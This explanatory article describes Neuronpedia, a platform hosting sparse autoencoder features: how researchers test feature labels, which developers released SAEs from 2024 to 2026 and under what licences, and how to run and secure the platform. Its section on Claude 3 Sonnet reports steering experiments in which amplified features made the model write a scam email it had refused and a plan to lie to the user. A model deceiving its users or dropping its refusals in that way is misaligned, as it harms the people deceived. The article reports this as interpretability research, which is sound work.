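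A feature can be active on a phrase for reasons that have little to do with the phrase's meaning. Neuronpedia's guide to this search uses the example of a sentence about Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*. When a user selects the title's tokens, the first result is a feature active on "Great".

She then reads the pages, mostly to compare each label with the examples under it, since the label is often slightly inaccurate. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which tests another way of writing explanations, discusses a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In its top examples, the most active token is always "forever". The feature could respond to the general idea or only to the word "forever", and these examples don't show whether it would also respond to "eternal". Similarly, if the examples for an API feature all contain the word "endpoint", reading alone cannot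 answer her question.

For that she needs the live test, with sentences on which the two hypotheses disagree.

| Test sentence | If the feature is for API endpoints | If it is for the word "endpoint" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the /users endpoint to list all accounts. | active | active |
| The trial's primary endpoint was survival after five years. | inactive | active |
| Send a GET request to /users to list all accounts. | active | inactive |

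Most people would think of the first sentence, but it doesn't help her choose between the hypotheses, because both predict the same result. The second and third can each rule out one of the hypotheses in its simple form. If the feature is active on all three, it may be for something broader, such as technical writing, and she needs new sentences. It may also be only weakly active on one of them, so she should record how strongly it activates, not just whether it does. A dozen well-chosen sentences can refute an explanation, but they can't prove that it holds for all text. Showing that the model uses the feature for anything takes an intervention such as steering.

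She can download the data behind the page to analyze the examples herself. Inserting "api/feature" after the site's name in the page's address returns the same information as JSON, a text format that programs can easily read. She could then count, for example, how many of the strongest activations come from different texts. The download gives her a copy of what she saw but no new evidence about the model. In *API and Exports*, Neuronpedia asks people who want data on thousands of features to use bulk exports instead.

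Finally, she puts the features in a public list with a description of what she found, and cites them in her paper. Each feature has a fixed identifier made up of the model, the SAE and the feature's number, such as gemma-2-2b@15-gemmascope-res-16k:2617. Published papers already cite features this way. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for instance, prints "gemma-2-9b/12-gemmascope-res-16k/146" next to a description about inflation and monetary policy. Any reader can use the identifier to find the page and repeat the tests. She can also share her text search, because Neuronpedia stores the results and shows them to anyone who opens the link.

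The identifier specifies a fixed direction in a particular SAE, but the explanation can change because other visitors can add new ones and vote for them. She should therefore copy the explanation into her paper, with the name of the model that wrote it and the date.

### Studies with features that other people trained

Researchers have used hosted features for larger studies. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) examines how reliably a feature responds to what it seems to be for. A feature whose top examples are all about watermelons might still miss many texts about watermelons, and its page would not show this, because the page only shows texts on which the feature was active. The paper defines a feature's sensitivity as the share of texts similar to its examples on which it is active. The team of a high-school student, an independent researcher and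 a Stanford University researcher used Google DeepMind's SAEs and thanked Neuronpedia for its API.

They randomly selected 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected 15 examples from 2 million tokens of the Pile, gave them to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Then they counted how many of the ten activated the feature. They left the feature's explanation out of the prompt because, in early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

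Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the language model had simply written bad texts, the team had people compare 62 texts that failed to activate their feature with real examples, without knowing which were which. People rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples, so the features had missed texts that people thought they should have responded to.

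These figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features. The others either had fewer than 15 examples in the sample or were often inactive when the team cut the examples down to about 20 tokens. Fifteen examples in 2 million tokens is a rate of 7.5 per million, so a feature that activates once per million tokens had practically no chance of being included. The study therefore provides little evidence about rare features, which are the main reason for training an SAE with a million features.

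A more practical use of hosted features is to choose training data. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, wanted to teach a model to follow instructions with only 100 examples from a much larger dataset. They ran the whole dataset through Gemma 3 12B and a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 24. Then they ranked the features by

importance = (average strength × length of the feature's direction) / entropy of its non-zero strengths

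Entropy measures how much the strengths vary, so the formula favours features that are strong, common and steady. The researchers kept the top four, added a fifth at random for variety and picked the 100 examples in which these five features were strongest on the last token. They then trained two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, on these examples. The comparison includes GRAPE, which picks examples close to what the model would already write, and S2L, which picks examples that a smaller model finds hard to learn.

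| Training examples | Llama, win rate | Llama, benchmarks | Qwen, win rate | Qwen, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 0.31% | 26.85% | 12.16% | 42.58% |
| 100 at random | 0.00% | 24.13% | 12.00% | 40.80% |
| 100 chosen by GRAPE | 0.28% | 23.85% | 15.60% | 41.10% |
| 100 chosen by S2L | 0.55% | 23.99% | 14.77% | 41.07% |
| 100 chosen by SAE features | 0.95% | 23.70% | 13.66% | 41.17% |

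The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. The SAE method had the highest win rate for Llama, at 0.95%, but with only 300 questions that is about three wins, compared with one for training on the whole dataset. For Qwen, the SAE method did better than random choice but worse than both other methods. Training on the whole dataset gave the best benchmark results for both models. Overall, SAE features were about as good a guide as the alternatives.

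The platform was less help in explaining why. When Swift and Psounis looked up the top features on Neuronpedia, three had no recorded activations and one had no explanation. The same four features ranked highest for both datasets, which suggests that they represent something common to all instructions and answers rather than either dataset's subject matter. Swift and Psounis didn't have to train the hosted SAE, but they still needed a server with two 48 GB graphics cards to run the models.

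*Follow the Features* used Neuronpedia's descriptions only to interpret features it had already selected. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of what happens inside models when they use software tools, is even more cautious. For each feature of interest, it collects the strongest examples from Neuronpedia or a local run, summarises them and drafts a short label from the summary. It uses Neuronpedia's description only to check the new label. This takes little work for a few dozen features and protects the study against the worst labels, but it can't correct for a sample that is too small, since both labels may rest on the same examples.

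### What the site covers in late 2026

In autumn 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed 35 releases, 40 models, more than five terabytes of data, and over 50 million searchable features and other vectors. Of the 40 models, 18 are versions of Google's Gemma and 12 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The rest come from Meta, OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek and EleutherAI. All 40 are open-weight, so the site has no features from Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

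Some releases on the list are not SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also counts 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and over 36,000 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, in 37 models. On the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, many post titles in 2025 were about SAEs and ways to explain them, while the newest tools in 2026 use other methods to read a model's activations.

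The releases differ in how many layers they cover. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope have SAEs for every layer, so a researcher can see where in the model a feature first appears. The company Goodfire released a single SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which covers only one layer. Researchers can use it to search for a concept or to steer the model with that concept, but not to find out how the model computes it.

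Many features also have no explanation. For example, the feature on the Gemma Scope 2 page with the large sample is active on 0.070% of tokens, or about 85,000 times in the sample, so there is plenty of evidence to base an explanation on. But under "Explanations" the page has only a button for generating one with Claude Haiku 4.5. Other features in the same release do have explanations, such as Neuronpedia's "documentation links and related topics".

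The main obstacle to explaining every feature is probably money. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, 50 million features would cost about $43,000 or $283,000. A large company can afford that, but it is a lot for a free website, and the work has to be repeated whenever a better explaining model is released. Swift and Psounis call the cost of automated interpretation a barrier to access.

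Even complete labels would not be enough for some users. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies models that sort texts into categories, argues that tools like Neuronpedia and SAEDashboard don't guide users to the features that matter for the task or show how the features relate to the model's predictions. Someone who wants to know why a model marked an email as spam can look up any feature that was active on it, but has to work out separately which of those features affected the decision.

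## What developers released of their own models' features, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each extracted millions of features from a commercial model. They published examples of the features but not the SAEs. Google and Alibaba published whole sets of SAEs, but only for models that the public can download. How much a developer publishes determines which of its claims others can check.

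### From a few figures to a full release

A developer that announces an SAE feature for, say, scam emails usually makes four claims: the feature is active on scam emails, strengthening it makes the model write them, the SAE as a whole reproduces the model's activations well, and anyone who trains an SAE the same way will get similar results.

If the developer publishes only figures in a paper, readers can check whether the printed texts are about scam emails, but they have to trust that the developer didn't pick the five clearest from a thousand mostly muddled texts.

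A viewer is a website with stored example texts for some or all of a model's features. If it includes random examples from the full range of activation strengths, readers can see whether texts that activate a scam feature weakly are also about scams. But, like a feature page, it can't show how many scam emails failed to activate the feature.

A hosted interface runs the model and the SAE on a visitor's own text. Visitors can write scam emails and honest requests for money, then compare how strongly the feature activates on each. If the host offers steering, they can also test the second claim. They can use only the features and inputs the host allows, and only while the host keeps the servers running.

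With the weights, researchers can test the third claim. They can measure the reconstruction error on any text, count dead features and study features the developer never mentioned. Some developers require people to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before downloading the weights. Researchers who get access can run the same checks as with open weights, but a reader who doubts their results must also get access before repeating the work.

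Open weights let outsiders run checks without the developer's agreement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and OpenAI's set for GPT-2. The study ran up to 100,000 activations from Wikipedia text through each SAE and measured how much of their variation it failed to reproduce.

Testing the fourth claim also requires the training code and data, which reveal steps that affect an SAE but can't be determined from its weights. For example, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Alibaba's SAEs for its Qwen models in *Qwen-Scope* and report that they excluded extremely large activations from training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out that they didn't give the exact cut-off, so anyone who measures these SAEs again has to choose one.

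### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and all three used activations from halfway through the model.

Anthropic published a long paper by Templeton and colleagues with a viewer attached. For each feature it discusses, the paper shows excerpts from the 20 texts that activated the feature most. In the web version, readers can click on the feature's number to see a larger, random set of examples. They can check whether the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on mentions of the bridge, and see what its weaker activations look like. They can also compare their judgement with that of Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, which rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features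 on a scale from 0 to 3. The team chose these four because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings don't apply to the millions of others.

The steering results are harder to check. When the team set the scam email feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a scam email it had refused to write before. With a secrecy feature at five times its normal maximum, it wrote a plan to lie to the user. Readers can see the prompts and answers, but they can't try other prompts or find out how often the steering fails.

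Outsiders can't check the figures for the SAEs as a whole either. Anthropic reports that 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were not active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live features. A feature that is active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never appearing in such a sample, assuming that its activations are independent. Some of the "dead" features may therefore have been rare ones, but only Anthropic can run the longer sample that would show how many.

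Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and that they therefore didn't report the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer. They don't explain which omissions were for safety and which were for competition.

Publishing the SAE weights would have revealed some of the omitted details. A decoder has one row for each position in the activation, so counting the rows gives the model's width, a strong clue to its size. This is an inference from how SAEs are built, and the paper doesn't give it as a reason for withholding the weights.

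The team chose not to link to the examples for one feature because they contain "rather unpleasant content". The feature is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence, and it contributed more than any other to Claude's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. The decision seems to have been more about taste than security, since the same paper prints excerpts for a feature about biological weapons.

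### GPT-4

OpenAI published results about two weeks later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. OpenAI released the training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a viewer with features from both models, but not the weights of the GPT-4 SAE. Its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), lists the released items and gives no reason for leaving out these weights.

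The GPT-4 results include an exact formula for the reconstruction error of an SAE with n features, k of which are active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error is expressed as a share of the error one would get by always predicting the average activation. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of 36% for an SAE with 1 million features and 30% for one with 16 million. The second term doesn't contain n and comes to 20%, so according to the formula, adding features can't bring the error below that. Outsiders can fit the same kind of formula to GPT-2 Small with OpenAI's code, but they can't test whether these numbers hold for GPT-4.

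They also depend on OpenAI's choice of measures. To test how much the reconstruction errors matter, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. Compared with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, a common baseline, the SAE preserves 98.2% of the model's performance. But setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor SAE looks good in comparison. The team preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. To its credit, OpenAI put this less flattering figure in its announcement, but without the weights nobody else can try a third measure.

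The GPT-2 SAEs are a partial substitute. They let other people confirm that the code works and that the training method leaves few dead features, but they can't show how good the GPT-4 SAE is, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. For GPT-4 itself, readers have the viewer, where they can read features' examples to check OpenAI's admission that many features have no clear pattern.

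### SAEs for models that people can download

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope at the end of July 2024, eight weeks after OpenAI's paper. Gemma Scope covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Lieberum and colleagues also released Mishax, a software tool they had used for much of the work. They hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Researchers who study Gemma are likely to build their tools around it, so a developer can have competitive reasons to publish as well as to withhold.

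Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the research team, it covers ten models: the five sizes of Gemma 3, each in its original form and in a version tuned for chat. Every layer has SAEs for three places, in two sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and at two levels of sparsity. One version of the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers, therefore has 3 × 2 × 2 × 62 = 744 of these SAEs. The set also includes transcoders for every layer. At four depths in each model, it has a wider choice of SAEs, the largest with a million features.

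The chat versions help anyone checking claims about safety, because refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse) mostly concern models tuned to talk to users. With SAEs for both versions, a researcher can also compare a feature before and after the tuning.

In their announcement, McDougall and colleagues show a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. It is much like the one Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but anyone with Gemma 3 and a suitable computer can test the Gemma feature on a thousand emails, strengthen it, or remove it to see how the model changes.

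The research team also writes that it has given fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority. This may limit how long Google's sets stay useful, because a set of SAEs fits only the model it was trained on. By autumn 2026 Neuronpedia had SAEs for the newer Gemma 4, but they came from David Chanin, the independent contributor whose Matryoshka SAEs are also on the site.

Meta develops the Llama models, but others have made the SAEs for them, and Neuronpedia's list of releases has none from Meta. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai made Llama Scope. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Scope covers each layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B.

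Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, started with a hosted interface. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a chat window where visitors could talk to Llama 3 8B while strengthening or weakening its features. Before opening the interface, the company filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features", along with example texts and messages that broke its rules. It described the filtering as part of its safety policy and offered safety researchers access to the removed features on request.

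The filter made it harder to check what the model contained. If a visitor searched for a feature about explosives and found nothing, the SAE might not have had one, or Goodfire might have removed it. Only someone with access to the removed features could tell which.

Later Goodfire released the weights of an SAE for one layer of the larger Llama 3.3 70B. That SAE was still on Neuronpedia in autumn 2026, months after the company closed its own interface. Other people can keep released weights available after a company stops supporting them, but they can't do the same for an interface that runs on the company's servers.

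Qwen Scope, released in spring 2026, is the largest set from a Chinese developer among these cases. Deng and colleagues count 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, with one SAE per layer in each group. Adding up the layers gives 544 SAEs with about 37 million features. All of the models except Qwen3.5 27B are base models, meaning they have not been tuned for chat.

Deng and colleagues released the SAEs but not the Alibaba in-house data they trained them on, and they give no reason for withholding it. Without the data, outsiders who find no feature for a topic can't tell whether the model lacks one or the SAEs' training text hardly mentioned the topic.

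Another team at Alibaba, He et al., trained SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They describe their settings in detail, including the batch size of 20,480 tokens and the 14 graphics processors they used. When the paper came out in June 2026, however, they had not released the weights or the code, which they promised for the coming months. Until that release, a well-equipped reader could train similar SAEs from the description but could not check the ones in the paper. For Qwen3 8B, the largest of the three models, the planned release covers only the first nine layers.

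### Licences and the model underneath

An SAE is of little use without the model's activations, so a researcher needs permission to use both the SAE and the model, which often have different terms.

| Release | Model | SAEs and features | Access to the SAEs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features | example texts only | no download |
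| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million features in the largest SAE | viewer only | no download |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | over 400 SAEs, over 30 million features | "freely available" weights | download after accepting Google's terms |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs for every layer and sublayer | open weights | download after accepting Meta's licence |
| Goodfire's SAE | Llama 3.3 70B | 1 SAE for one layer | published weights | download after accepting Meta's licence |
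| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 10 versions of Gemma 3 | at least 4 SAEs for each of three places per layer, with up to 1 million features each | weights on Hugging Face | download after accepting Google's terms |
| Qwen Scope, 2026 | 7 Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 SAEs, about 37 million features | weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope, with some uses prohibited | open download |

Google and Meta require people to accept their terms on Hugging Face before downloading the versions of Gemma and Llama in the table, though these are usually called open models. Meta also asks for a name and contact details. Someone who refuses, or whose request Meta rejects, can still download Llama Scope but can't use it to find out whether a feature is active on any word. With the SAE alone, they could compare the directions of its features and find near-duplicates, but do little else. Even listing the tokens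 that a feature promotes requires weights from the model.

Even if the SAE weights for GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet had been published, outsiders would also have needed access to the model's activations to test the features. A developer can provide that access through a hosted interface without releasing the model, but it then has to pay for the servers and decide what visitors may do.

A hosted copy also helps with gated models, because visitors to Neuronpedia can test a Llama feature without downloading Llama. This matters in practice for the 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

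It is less clear whether a model's licence also covers the SAE. This depends on how the licence defines a derived work, because the SAE contains none of the model's parameters but every number in it comes from training on the model's activations. Other parts of a feature page may have their own terms. For its Llama 3 8B interface, for example, Goodfire used a model from Meta, a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations for training, and labels written by Anthropic's Claude. Anyone copying all of this into a product would have had to read several sets of terms.

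Google's announcements of its own SAEs don't name a licence. Lieberum and colleagues call the first set "freely available", and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to the weights of the second. This access is enough for people who only want to run experiments, but anyone who wants to sell something based on the SAEs, or republish them in a changed form, needs to check the terms that come with the files.

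Qwen Scope's SAEs have stricter conditions than the models. Alibaba published the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use and doesn't prohibit particular purposes. Deng and colleagues' terms for the SAEs prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". They also ban using them to produce harmful content, including pornographic, violent or discriminatory material and anything that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks the rules automatically loses their authorisation, and the project's owner has the final say on interpreting them.

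The team's reason for these rules is that interpretability research doesn't yet have sufficient safeguards against misuse. But it is hard to tell what the first rule prohibits, because much of the report is about using the SAEs to change what models do. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to suppress its features for Chinese so that it would stop slipping into Chinese when answering in other languages. The share of answers with this fault fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. A company that did the same for its own chatbot would be changing the model for a commercial purpose, and it is unclear whether the rule allows that. Alibaba would also have trouble enforcing the rules, since it can withdraw permission but can't delete the files from other people's computers.

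### Methods from Anthropic, models from other companies

Since 2025, Anthropic has often published a method and helped produce a working version for another developer's open-weight model, without releasing a version that people can run on Claude.

The first example was the circuit tracer, which draws attribution graphs. These diagrams show which features influenced which others on one prompt. Anthropic had introduced the method in a paper that included graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, then worked with the company on an open-source version. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) announced that visitors to Neuronpedia could use the tool to make graphs for Gemma 2 2B and had already made almost 5,000. The tool used transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope, so the public could use Anthropic's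 method largely because Google had released its weights.

Neuronpedia also has graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same menus as those for Gemma. A visitor who thinks a Gemma graph is misleading can change a word in the prompt and generate a new graph. Visitors cannot generate new graphs for Haiku, so they can dispute an interpretation only by using the graphs Anthropic chose to publish.

In May 2026, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders, pairs of models that turn activations into text and back again, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, along with the software for training more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn that the text can be wrong and ask readers to help develop reliable tests. Outsiders can do this for Gemma and Llama because they can choose the input and compare it with the resulting text, but they can't assume that the error rate would be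 the same for Claude.

The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method for studying activations, was the first item on Neuronpedia's list of releases in autumn 2026. All the models on the site are open-weight, so visitors can use this method, too, only on models from developers other than Anthropic.

These releases are more useful for checking Anthropic's work than OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs were for checking its GPT-4 results. Llama 3.3 70B is a large, fairly modern chat model, while GPT-2 Small was five years old in 2024 and could barely write a coherent page. If a method works on Llama, that is reasonable evidence that it can work on Claude, but much weaker evidence for any particular finding about Claude, such as what a certain feature does.

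Lin doesn't explain why visitors can't use the tools on Claude, and neither do Lin and Chanin. The reasons Templeton and colleagues gave in 2024 probably still apply, but those were about one model and one paper.

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Because the weights were public, Andy Arditi, an outside researcher, could train SAEs for it without waiting for OpenAI to release its own. Neuronpedia now hosts Arditi's SAEs.

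## Opening the platform's code and database in 2025, and managing access keys

Until March 2025, only Decode Research, the small organisation behind Neuronpedia, could run the site. Anyone could download the SAE weights used for many of its pages from Hugging Face, but the pages, the search and the live tests depended on Decode Research's servers. If it had shut them down, as Goodfire later did with its own interface, other researchers would have had to rebuild the site from scratch.

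On 31 March 2025 Lin released the site's code and data. The code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Decode says on its fundraising page that the data is MIT-licensed too. The data took up over 4 terabytes and covered 11 models. It included more than 60 million features and other vectors, more than 50 million explanations and more than 3 billion activations. If each of those activations is one stored example text, the average is about 50 per feature. Going by these round numbers, at least roughly ten million features had no explanation, since some features have several.

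Lin had decided on the release two months earlier and paused most other major changes to clean up and document the code. Until then, the database structure had changed considerably from week to week, which would have kept breaking other people's copies. One of his reasons for opening the code was that Neuronpedia's few engineers had become a bottleneck. To add AxBench, a Stanford test of steering methods, they had to build a way to search "concepts", an alternative to SAE features. With open code, the researchers who invent a method can program the part they understand best and leave the interface to Neuronpedia.

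Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code wasn't documented or organised well enough for other people to use. By mid-April 2026, the project had 98 forks on GitHub (copies people make to change the code) and 72 open issues (mostly fault reports and requests). The forks show that people copied the code, but not how many got a working site running.

### How the parts fit together

Neuronpedia is made up of several programs that can run on different computers. The project's main guide to the code is its README file. In the version of April 2026, Neuronpedia lists four parts:

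- The web application produces the pages and answers API requests.
- The database stores features, activations, explanations, user accounts and lists. It uses Postgres, a free database program.
- An inference server runs a model and its SAEs for live tests, text searches and steering. Each model needs its own server.
- An explanation server writes and scores explanations, using EleutherAI's open-source software Delphi.

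There is also a graph server for attribution graphs.

When a visitor opens a feature page, the web application only has to look up the feature in the database. For a live test, it sends the visitor's text to the inference server for that model, so a copy of the database alone can't run live tests. The inference server runs very slowly without a graphics processor.

Attribution graphs are handled differently because their files are so large. According to Neuronpedia's guide to the graph server, even a graph for the prompt "1 2 " takes up about 2 MB, and some graphs exceed 100 MB. The graph server uploads each file directly to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and the visitor downloads it from there.

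The developers documented exactly which requests the inference and explanation servers accept, so a group can replace one part and keep the rest. It could, for example, use Neuronpedia's pages with its own inference server, or take only Neuronpedia's inference server and build something new on top. Lin demonstrated this with an app called Steerify, which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, built from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt.

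Neuronpedia supports only one inference server at a time on a personal computer, because most computers don't have enough memory for more. Someone who wants to compare a feature in GPT-2 Small with one in Gemma 2 2B has to stop one server and start the other.

The public site now runs its models with interp-engine, an open-source program that Lin announced in *Introducing* (2026). The program does all of the site's production work, including live tests, steering and attribution graphs. It can read or change a model's activations at 34 places, which have the same names in every model. Lin reports that on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, interp-engine processes over 40 times as much text per second as Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software for running models.

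A copy set up with the April instructions may not run models in the same way as the site. Programs don't always compute the same activations from the same model, although they should. Lin's team compared interp-engine's output with that of other programs on more than 50 models and found wrong results in several of the others. A researcher whose local numbers differ from those on the public page should check which program produced each before concluding anything about the feature.

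### Four ways to reach the data

A researcher can read the data on the website, request it through the API, download it in bulk or import it into a copy of the site.

| | Cost to the researcher | How current | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | free, no setup | live | no way to analyse thousands of features at once |
| API | free, some programming | live | little, but collecting many features is slow |
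| Bulk export | free, plus disk space and download time | as of the export | SAEs not yet exported, and all live tests |
| Own copy | a computer with at least 16 GB of memory, setup time, and a graphics processor for larger models | as of the import | everything the owner has not imported or set up |

The API is convenient for a few hundred features. At one request per second, fetching the 16,384 features of a small Gemma Scope SAE would take four and a half hours, and fetching 50 million features would take 19 months. A bulk export avoids these separate requests. Downloading all 4 terabytes would take almost four days at 100 megabits per second, but most studies need only one or two SAEs.

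Neuronpedia's accounts of how complete its exports are don't agree. In its older guide, Neuronpedia offers exports for some SAEs and says it can usually send others within 48 hours of an email request. Lin's announcement describes a collection that included all the site's public data in March 2025, and the April 2026 README links to it, so this collection is the better place to start. Researchers have to check whether exports exist for SAEs added after March 2025.

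Exports and imported copies also go out of date. If someone corrects a bad explanation on the public site, the old one remains in every copy people have already downloaded. A paper based on an export should therefore give the export's date.

A new copy of the platform starts with an empty database. To fill it, the owner opens an administration page and picks a source (Neuronpedia's word for one SAE or a similar set of features at one place in a model). Each source can take up to an hour to load, so getting one for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers could take half a day.

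Neuronpedia calls the administration page "finicky". If an import stops halfway, it can't resume, and the owner has to restart it by hand. The owner also has to check that all the data arrived, because the page doesn't. An incomplete import is easy to overlook because the result looks like a normal site with fewer features. Someone who searches it for "parrots" and finds nothing may conclude that the SAE has no feature for parrots.

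Counting the features would catch some of these failures. If the SAE has 16,384 features and the database has 15,000, part of the import is missing. Missing example texts would not change the count, but comparing a few random pages with the public site could catch them.

Search by meaning relies on an OpenAI model, so anyone running their own copy of the platform needs an OpenAI API key. Without one, the search returns no results, which looks the same as a search that worked and found nothing.

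### The shared demo database

At first, new users could avoid all of this. The early version of the README, preserved in a copy of the project, describes a demo setup in which the user's computer ran only the web application. The application connected over the internet to a database and inference servers that Neuronpedia ran for everyone. Building it took about ten minutes, and the user could then browse, test and steer features without importing anything or owning a graphics processor.

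The demo had three sets of SAEs. One covered every layer of GPT-2 Small, another covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the third covered one layer of a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

Everyone's copy used the same database, so Neuronpedia made it read-only to stop users from changing or deleting what others saw. But this also meant that nobody could save anything new, including explanations. Users who wanted to add their own data had to set up their own database.

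Neuronpedia's README (2026) no longer includes the demo setup. The contents list in a copy dated 4 March 2026 omits it, and the 14 April text has no instructions for it. The same is true of a button that created a copy of the site on Vercel, a web hosting service. Neuronpedia gives no reason for these changes in either version. Lin's 2025 announcement still mentions a public demo environment, but the README is newer, so new users may not find one.

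Without the demo, trying out the software takes much longer. A new user has to build the web application, import at least one source and start an inference server before testing the first sentence. The public website is easier for people who only want to study features. Losing the demo mostly affects people who want to modify the code, who could previously see the effect of an edit on real data within minutes.

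### What each access key opens

An access key is a secret string that identifies a person or program to a server and determines what that person or program may do. Most Neuronpedia users need no more than one, the API key for their own account, but people who run their own copy of the platform have to manage several.

| Access key | What it opens | What a leak would allow |
|---|---|---|
| User's API key | a Neuronpedia account, from a program | saving bookmarks and uploading vectors in the user's name |
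| Database login, read-only | whatever stored data the login covers | copying that data, possibly including email addresses and saved searches |
| Database login, writable | the same data, with permission to change it | altering or deleting features, explanations and accounts |
| Inference server secret | live tests, text searches and steering on one model | using the owner's hardware |
| Explanation server secret | writing and scoring explanations | using the owner's hardware, and any paid model the server is connected to |
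| Graph server secret | attribution graphs and steering | using the owner's hardware |
| Hugging Face token | gated models that its owner may download | downloading those models in the owner's name, or changing the owner's files if the token permits it |
| OpenAI key | search by meaning | using other OpenAI services at the owner's expense, unless the key excludes them |
| S3 storage key | uploads to the owner's file storage | adding files or overwriting existing ones |

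Users can get a free API key from the account page on Neuronpedia's website. Anyone can read a feature's data in a browser, but a program needs the key for actions tied to an account. An example in the documentation for Neuronpedia's Python library uploads a vector for dinosaurs to layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then uses it to steer the model. When asked for a one-sentence story, the model writes about the last dinosaur. The result includes a shareable link.

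The example program has a placeholder in its code where the real key should go. Copying this approach is risky because researchers often publish their code, and the key would be published with it. Neuronpedia also explains how to keep the key in a separate settings file, which is safer only if the researcher leaves that file out when publishing the rest of the folder.

**A writable database login** is the most dangerous key on the list. Its holder could delete everything, but a group with a backup would notice and recover. Small changes are worse because they are harder to notice. If somebody swapped the explanations of two features, both pages would still look normal, and a researcher might rely on the wrong label for months. A leaked read-only login can't be used to change data, but its effects are harder to undo, because the owner can cancel the login but can't get back the data that someone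 copied with it.

**The server secrets** have weak defaults. The secret for the inference and explanation servers is "public" unless the owner changes it, and Neuronpedia's graph server has no secret until the owner sets one. These defaults are harmless on a laptop that other computers can't reach, but on a university network, anyone who can reach the server could use it. Because a model occupies the whole graphics processor, the first sign of outside use might be that the group's own tests slow down.

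**A Hugging Face token** is needed because some models are gated. For example, the graph server can load Gemma 2 2B only with a token from someone who has accepted Google's terms. Hugging Face lets users restrict what a token can do, and a server that downloads a single model needs only permission to read it.

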